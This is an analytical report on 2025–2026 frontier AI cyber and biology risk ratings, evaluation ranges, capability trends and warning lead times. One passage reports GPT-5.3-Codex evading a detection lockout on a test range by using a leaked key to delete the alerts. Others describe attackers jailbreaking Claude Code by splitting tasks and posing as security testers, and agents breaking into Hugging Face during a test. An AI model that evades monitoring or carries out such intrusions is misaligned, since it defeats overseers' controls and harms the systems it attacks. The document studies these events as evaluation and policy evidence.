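On the February set, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9, but on the December set GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more. The models that came between these two did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the newest model was not always the most capable. OpenAI had repaired one scenario after GPT-5.2-Codex passed it in an unintended way, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version.

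A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so the pass rate measures how many kinds of attack the model can sometimes complete, but not how reliably it completes them.

### The first precautionary High

By late 2025, OpenAI was judging cyber capability by three skills it had found in every severe past incident it studied: discovering advanced flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to do so at scale. It measured these skills with professional capture-the-flag tasks, the cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a public set of real web application flaws that the model must find and exploit.

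A model had to reach a set score, which OpenAI calls a canary threshold, on all three tests before OpenAI would consider it High. Passing all three does not guarantee a High rating, but it can bring in the High safeguards at once. Reaching one of Google's similar alert thresholds leads instead to a response plan.

GPT-5.2-Codex fell short in December because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released on 5 February, eleven weeks after the company's November warning, reported that the new model had passed all three tests. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model's cyber capability was High but could not rule it out.

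On capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. If OpenAI kept its December pass mark, that mark was between the two scores. Of the three tests, the cyber range showed the clearest progress. OpenAI singled out a scenario in which the model found a modified program by itself, analyzed it and used it to take over a server. Earlier models had needed to be told key details.

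Irregular's results were less impressive. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% at avoiding detection. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had rated below High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage operations.

The range is easier than a real network. It has less clutter to search through, and most scenarios have no defenses that could interrupt an intruder. In one scenario with defenses, too many alerts lock the model out for a while. GPT-5.3-Codex set off the alerts, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI removed the key, the model kept trying similar tricks but failed. Its workarounds are good evidence of resourcefulness, but its failure without the key is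 evidence against a High rating, which concerns "reasonably hardened targets".

OpenAI's decision makes more sense as a precaution than as a finding about the model's capability. The model narrowly passed one test, matched its predecessor on another and did better on a cyber range that is easier than real-world targets. But OpenAI had been building the safeguards for months. As with ChatGPT agent, a false alarm would also do less harm than a missed danger.

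The cyber safeguards are looser than the biology ones because defenders need the same skills as attackers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful actions, such as stealing data from other people's systems, but left its more advanced abilities available to anyone logged in. Automated monitors check for suspicious use and can send risky requests to a weaker model. People who often do high-risk work must verify their identity to keep full access.

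A month later OpenAI applied similar safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* described High as "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger. Irregular's evidence had become stronger by then, since GPT-5.4 completed some of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, though the model still did worse in long scenarios that required it to stay logically consistent.

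### A real espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic had discovered the campaign in mid-September and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

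The attackers had split the work into small, innocent-looking requests and told Claude it was helping a security firm test its defenses. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

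Security researchers outside Anthropic raised several doubts:

- Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same intruders or check its account.
- The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret, because attackers have long used ordinary scripts to automate much of this work.
- The group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools, so Claude may have added speed more than skill.
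- Anthropic sells AI for cyber defense and stood to gain from the attention.

Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic could see how the attackers used its product, so its report is good evidence that they relied heavily on Claude. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how many organizations the group would have broken into without AI. A state-backed group presumably had skilled staff already, and the main benefit may have been that fewer of them could attack more targets.

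That benefit still matters for OpenAI's ratings, because its High threshold concerns the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, including skilled labor. In August, GPT-5 could not solve any range scenario unaided. A few weeks later, people were using a rival's model in attacks that sometimes succeeded. Both could happen because the attackers chose the targets, supplied the tools and made the key decisions, while OpenAI's main range test gives a model no such help.

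In August, OpenAI had also tested models on the range with hints, which is closer to how the spies worked. Given a rough plan of the attack, a smaller version of GPT-5 became the first model to break into the simulated online shop. From November, OpenAI reported only whether models could complete the scenarios by themselves.

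## The 2026 cyber models as a check on the earlier trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling about every eight months, which gave forecasters one good trend line to extend into 2026. Forecasts based on it would have been fairly good until February 2026 and poor from April.

### How fast the horizon was doubling

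According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. At that rate, the length of tasks models can handle would grow about 5.9 times in a year, or 2^(12/4.7), compared with about 2.8 times under the earlier estimate. If a model can handle one-hour tasks today, a successor a year later would handle tasks of just under three hours at the earlier rate and nearly six at the new one. After two years, the figures would be eight hours and 34.

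Some of the difference may come from the period each estimate covers. The older one starts in early 2023, and the newer one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar difference using a single set of 291 tasks, which it tested with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months measured from 2024.

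| Estimate | Counted from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Evidence available in 2025 already suggested that the eight-month estimate was too slow. The institute had called it an upper bound, and its own scores had risen faster that year than the year before. METR's results on software tasks, which are not hacking tasks but require some of the same skills, also suggested a faster pace. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that the institute later suggested hacking ability may be a byproduct of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

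Either of the institute's estimates would have fit the first few months. In mid-2025 the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert an hour or a little more. By February 2026, an hour would have grown to two hours at the old rate and to just over three at the new one. Lyptus Research put that month's two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at roughly three hours. The two organizations used different tasks, so the close match with the new rate is partly luck.

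### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. AISI had tested the model beforehand, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

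The bigger change was on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the range. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
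| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The July rows come from a joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, summarizes the results.

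The later version of Mythos Preview also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before. The institute had only received a newer version of the same model, which shows that a model's first test results can go out of date within weeks.

At the end of April, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The institute had put Mythos Preview at 73% a few weeks earlier, so the small lead is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was more capable.

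Both models were well above both of the institute's trend lines, but it is hard to say how far above. The institute measures the horizon at 80% reliability and allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per task. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so the results show that the horizons are long but not how long they are.

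The institute estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times longer, or 4.9 doublings. If the horizon doubled every eight months, it would reach eight hours around the start of 2029, and if it doubled every 4.7 months, around September 2027. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, but starting from a model with twice the horizon makes these dates only one doubling time earlier. Mythos Preview apparently reached eight hours in the spring of 2026, well before either date, if six tasks are enough to judge by.

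### Was the Mythos jump overstated?

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the claim of exaggeration against all the public evidence Epoch could find.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into a single index so that it could compare models that had not all taken the same tests. It drew a straight trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

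On this measure, the earlier trend would have predicted a model as strong as Mythos Preview in November 2026 instead of April, a much smaller error than the time horizons imply. Epoch AI's figure is probably the better guide because it draws on many tests, while the horizon depends on a handful of long tasks that the newest models nearly always complete. Epoch AI's figure isn't fully independent evidence, though, because its index includes the institute's own capture-the-flag tasks and ranges, along with companies' published scores for their own models.

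Epoch AI found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had seemed so similar. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the tests were nearly saturated. The gap became clear on newer and harder tests.

Those tests mostly measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large improvement at this, but was less sure about its ability to find unknown flaws. After the model's release, reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, which suggests a jump in that ability. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for this work, so much of the rise may reflect people searching more. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found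 only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the project had used before.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not "just hype", and that wide access to them would force people to fix software flaws much faster. The absence of a catastrophe within weeks of GPT-5.5's launch, which skeptics cite, is weak evidence about its capability, because that outcome also depends on safeguards, defenders and whether attackers had learned to use the model.

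### OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical, the top level of its framework, for an upcoming model called Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met that threshold. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra.

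A model is Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, with no human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

OpenAI's ratings of High had been precautions, at least at first. This one was a positive finding. OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence:

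- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of 41 flaws in a widely used browser component. Kimi K3 had scored 32% in July.
- OpenAI worried that answers to that test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version with 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and processed far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
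- In tests led by experts, Astra turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks.

These results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not say how many would be enough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was more guarded, concluding that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may differ mainly over what counts as hardened.

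Because a Critical rating requires safeguards during development, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules and delayed parts of the model's training and launch. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents running a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. At launch, OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

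The 2025 record gave no basis for confidently predicting a Critical cyber rating in 2026. In August 2025, GPT-5 could not complete any scenario on OpenAI's cyber range unaided. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in cyber seven months after its first High, while its flagship models have remained at High in biology since July 2025.

### The institute's hardest range

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the institute built harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberate way in.

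GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November, solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a success rate below 78% would solve all 12 less than one time in 20.

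The institute considered the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are most relevant to the second condition, because the models received only an objective. The institute also saw the models run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on the institute's earlier ranges.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

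- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public can do with them.
- Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra managed to avoid detection only 52% of the time.
- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.
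- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. One of the usual Windows protections was off, and the software lacked security updates from September onward.

The extra starting access made the network considerably easier, since it let the models skip a stage that the institute had meant to test. It affects the comparison between models less, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access. The lack of defenders is probably the largest difference between this test and an attack on a well-run company, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice.

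The lack of human help and a limited budget put the models at a disadvantage, and the institute regards the results as a minimum. The range test did not directly measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gives the UK cyber defense agency's interpretation of the result.

### What counts as a jump

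The success rate on the Zero Energy range rose from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. This jump may overstate the improvement, because a range counts only complete attacks, and a model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first.

On The Last Ones, the institute counted steps as well as complete attacks. Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed about two thirds. That is a solid gain, though less dramatic than being the first model to finish. The count of complete attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If three successes fell at random among the two models' 20 attempts, all three would go to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time.

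A long chain also magnifies small improvements, as in the earlier nine-step example. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to complete the chain in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% of the time to complete it in 60%. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore have differed by only about two percentage points per step, although one finished twice as often.

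Scores that rise gradually have the opposite weakness, because they saturate. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.2 had already scored 100% in December 2025, so the test could not show further progress in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On avoiding detection, where scores still had room to rise, GPT-6 Astra's 52% was about the same as GPT-5.2's 53%. If Irregular's test stayed the same, this skill did not improve in a year when other skills improved quickly.

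Two models that both always succeed can still differ in time and cost. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The number of tokens testers let a model use can also change the size of a jump. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the limit was raised from two million tokens per task to ten million. That 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus Research's own doubling rate, more than the seven months by which Epoch AI found Mythos Preview ahead of trend. The institute keeps its token limit fixed so that it can compare models over time, but this hides part of recent models' advantage because they gain the most from a higher limit. The institute says that without a limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon.

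The trend lines also rest on few models. The institute checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This supports the estimate of the past trend, but it helps much less with the question the institute left open in the spring, whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, counted Opus 4.6, which came two months before Mythos Preview, as a notable jump, and the Astra models make a one-time jump look even less likely.

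The best evidence on whether anyone could have foreseen this comes from the institute, which had years of private results and built Zero Energy after seeing what Mythos Preview could do. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027. The forecasters with the most data correctly predicted that capability would rise but underestimated how fast, even after they had raised their estimates.

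## Whether the rise was gradual and the warning usable

In most cases so far, a developer publicly warned that a threshold was near before it treated a model as having crossed it. The lead times varied widely.

| Case | First public notice | Model treated as having crossed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | 25 February 2025, with deep research | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 142 days |
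| Same case, from OpenAI's formal notice | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| Anthropic, biology, CBRN-3 | 24 February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 87 days |
| Google, CBRN level 1 | 1 August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Same day, though Google later judged the model below the level | None |
| Google, cyber uplift level | By 9 May 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not crossed by Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 | Nine months or more |
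| OpenAI, cyber, High | 18 November 2025, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | 79 days |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026, Astra | 25 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore gave between 11 and 20 weeks' notice of their first precautionary designations. These figures are uncertain, partly because what counts as notice is debatable. OpenAI put its February warning about biology in one paragraph on page 17 of the system card for a web research tool. Its June warning was a separate announcement, which the press covered, as in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A hospital planner was much more likely to hear the June warning, which came 29 days before the designation.

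Specialists noticed the earlier warnings. Anthropic gave its warning in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, and the commentary *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* summarized it at the time as "we are rapidly approaching the danger zone".

The companies also chose when the lead times ended. OpenAI could have rated o3 High in April 2025, which would have cut its lead time to about seven weeks without any change in what the models could do. A short lead time can therefore mean either that a company was surprised or that it acted early out of caution.

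### How long safeguards took

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, about seven months before it released Claude Opus 4. If it had started work on the day of its public warning, it would have had only 87 days before the release. When OpenAI gave its February warning, it was already filtering dangerous material out of its training data and monitoring for biological misuse. By June it had early versions of the new safeguards running on o3.

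The companies were ready because they had begun preparing before they issued public warnings. Those warnings were useful mainly to people outside the companies, who had not seen the internal results and had not yet started preparing.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards can improve a lot in a few months. The UK AI Security Institute attacked two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to questions about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes of expert time for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The two systems may come from different companies, so the difference may not all be due to six months of progress.

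The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about 10% of the variation). Safeguards improved where companies worked on them. The institute has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so misuse of a "ready" company's models is slower and more difficult but still possible.

Outsiders need longer to act on a warning. In February OpenAI encouraged tighter physical security for dangerous materials, and in June it called for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders. Few legislatures could pass a screening law in 142 days, let alone enforce one.

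### Abrupt or smooth

How much warning is possible depends partly on whether abilities arrive gradually. Researchers were debating this before OpenAI or Anthropic had published a capability threshold. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. If dangerous skills behave this way, tests of today's models reveal little about the next one.

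Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵.

| Each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
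| Whole answer right | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

A model that improves by ten points at every step will seem to improve very little and then climb steeply if only perfect answers earn credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family to give partial credit for nearly right answers, the sudden gains became steady. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Small tests can make gains look sudden too, because a model that can solve 1% of a given kind of problem has a 37% chance of scoring zero on a set of 100.

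Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility, and later work suggested that some jumps could be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on certain tasks performance rose sharply once a model's loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a particular level, even with graded scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could then predict whether it would appear in models that used up to four times as much computing power.

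A rating such as High is pass-or-fail, so it makes a rise look more sudden than it was. OpenAI's biology rating changed between April and July 2025, although its models' scores on four question sets hardly moved. The UK institute's graded biology scores had risen gradually, by about a point a month for three years.

Cyber is less clear. The long-run rise looks smooth on the time horizon, which has no pass mark. Lyptus Research's estimates, which The Decoder reported, run from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is about eight and a half doublings, and they have been getting faster.

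But even with graded scoring, cyber capability rose faster from late 2025 than before, and the rise probably included at least one real jump. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's score on professional hacking tasks rose from 27% to 76% in about three months, although some of that gain came from better elicitation.

Even a smooth rise in scores gives usable warning only if somebody knows at what score the danger begins. Suppose nobody can say whether OpenAI's High threshold for cyber corresponds to a time horizon of two hours or eight. At Lyptus Research's recent rate of 5.7 months per doubling, that uncertainty would amount to more than 11 months, over four times as long as the 79 days of notice. OpenAI gave no biology score that would earn a High rating, and Google gave none for its cyber level, so outsiders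 could see the scores rising but not how far they were from the thresholds.

### What experts expected

Experts outside the companies were badly wrong about the timing. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. One question was when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

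Most participants in the survey thought no model would beat a top-performing group until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that o3 could match such a group by April 2025, within months of the survey. The forecast was therefore too late by at least around five years, although matching a team is slightly easier than beating it. Models had probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

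The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model reached the virology milestone of matching the top team.

A later survey casts doubt on that fivefold increase. Parry and colleagues put a similar question to a different panel after August 2025, when o3 had already reached the milestone, and the median answer was still 0.3%. Some of the panel may not have heard about o3, and the wording differed. People may also find a test result less alarming once it has happened than when they imagine it, particularly if the world looks much the same as before.

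The same panel made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, expecting AI to help novices in the Active Site trial far more than it did. The companies' notices in February 2025 gave the public new information, because informed outsiders had not expected those test results until years later. But nobody was good at judging how much danger the results implied.

### How long a warning lasts

Safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who can download a model's weights can strip out its training to refuse and run it where nobody is watching. The UK institute therefore sees safeguards as a way to buy time. They help maintain the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before attackers can use a capability, in which people can fix software, improve screening and put the technology to good use. If safeguards on closed models hold, and attackers have to wait for an open-weight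 model of equal strength, then roughly

adaptation buffer ≈ lead time + open-weight lag

In December 2025, the institute put the lag on general tests at four to eight months, depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

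In cyber, the lag has mostly been longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months by July 2026. On single tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber. OpenAI gave notice of that rating in November, 79 days ahead, and GLM-5.2 came out four months after the rating. Defenders who acted on the notice at once had about seven months to prepare.

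In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave an estimate near the top of that range. The best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place GLM-5.3 between GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

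Pass-or-fail scoring also distorts the open-weight lag. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack, in April 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts in July, so the lag measured by first success was three months. But Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Measured by average progress, Kimi K3 was about level with a five-month-old model and still behind Mythos Preview. The three-month figure is more relevant to a defender who worries about any success at all.

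The open-weight lag is harder to estimate in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. If the general lag of three to eight months applied, OpenAI's February 2025 warning would have given society about eight to thirteen months, and its June warning about four to nine. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the risky requests in the test.

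The reasoning behind the 2025 biology safeguards also fails for open-weight models. Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which would give a company many chances to notice. Someone running a model on their own hardware can ask unlimited questions without any company seeing them.

Attackers may not have to pay much either. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, though DeepSeek's model got less far. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update, so the buffer had already run out for flaws of that kind.

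### Ready at release

The most favorable reading of 2025 is that the warnings worked. OpenAI and Anthropic had set thresholds in advance and said publicly when their models were approaching them. They had stronger safeguards running on the day they released the models that might need them, without waiting for proof that they did. Teran, who works on biosecurity at NTI, a nonprofit that tries to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for this in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*.

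Testing before release also let outsiders improve the safeguards. The UK institute found seven broad attacks on ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed them before launch. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called this the first case its writer knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer.

A company can always have safeguards ready at release by releasing later, so passing that test doesn't show that the warning came early enough for people who had no say over the release date. OpenAI and Anthropic did follow their own rules requiring safeguards before release, which is worth something.

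Those people matter, because company safeguards are only part of the protection experts were counting on. Williams and colleagues asked experts what would happen if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if companies also adopted defenses against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Only governments can make that screening compulsory. The day after ChatGPT agent came out, Transformer complained that society was still moving too slowly on screening.

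Teran also left the main practical questions open, including how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would catch a determined attacker. The two companies could use the warning, at least by the standard they had set themselves, but there is much less evidence that anyone else could.

### Companies warning about themselves

A harsher reading is that the warning was weak because the public had to rely on companies to report on their own products. The companies built the models, chose the tests, set the thresholds and decided when to report. They also changed the rules. OpenAI replaced its framework between its February notice and its July decision, and o3 was among the first models it assessed under the new version. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and Google redefined its levels between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini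 3. Several tests were saturated or flat, so the decisions depended largely on the companies' judgment.

About a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety information. According to Transformer, testers then found that Grok 4 would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. The lead-time table has no row for companies that release models without safety information, so it overstates how much warning the public can expect from the industry as a whole.

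This is less convincing as a criticism of the 2025 warnings themselves. The UK institute's private tests supported the warnings, and no company controlled those results. By mid-2024 models had beaten the experts on biology questions and on troubleshooting in text, and by the end of that year they could write feasible protocols. Companies also had a reason to keep quiet, since a High rating could block a release, although talk of danger can also advertise a model's power. The rule changes do not seem to have delayed the designations. OpenAI's High threshold for biology still concerned novices after the rewrite, and saturated tests lead to an earlier precautionary designation.

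These warnings were fairly honest, as far as outsiders can check, but they reached the public because two companies chose to publish them, and such warnings still depend on companies' goodwill.

### A false alarm?

Skeptics can say that the companies warned of something that did not happen. In December 2024, two months before the first notices, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature". The largest laboratory trial later found that novices with mid-2025 models did no better at completing the core tasks than novices without them. Of the 65 forecasters who answered Parry and colleagues again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The safeguards also blocked some harmless biology, and too many warnings may lead people to ignore an important one.

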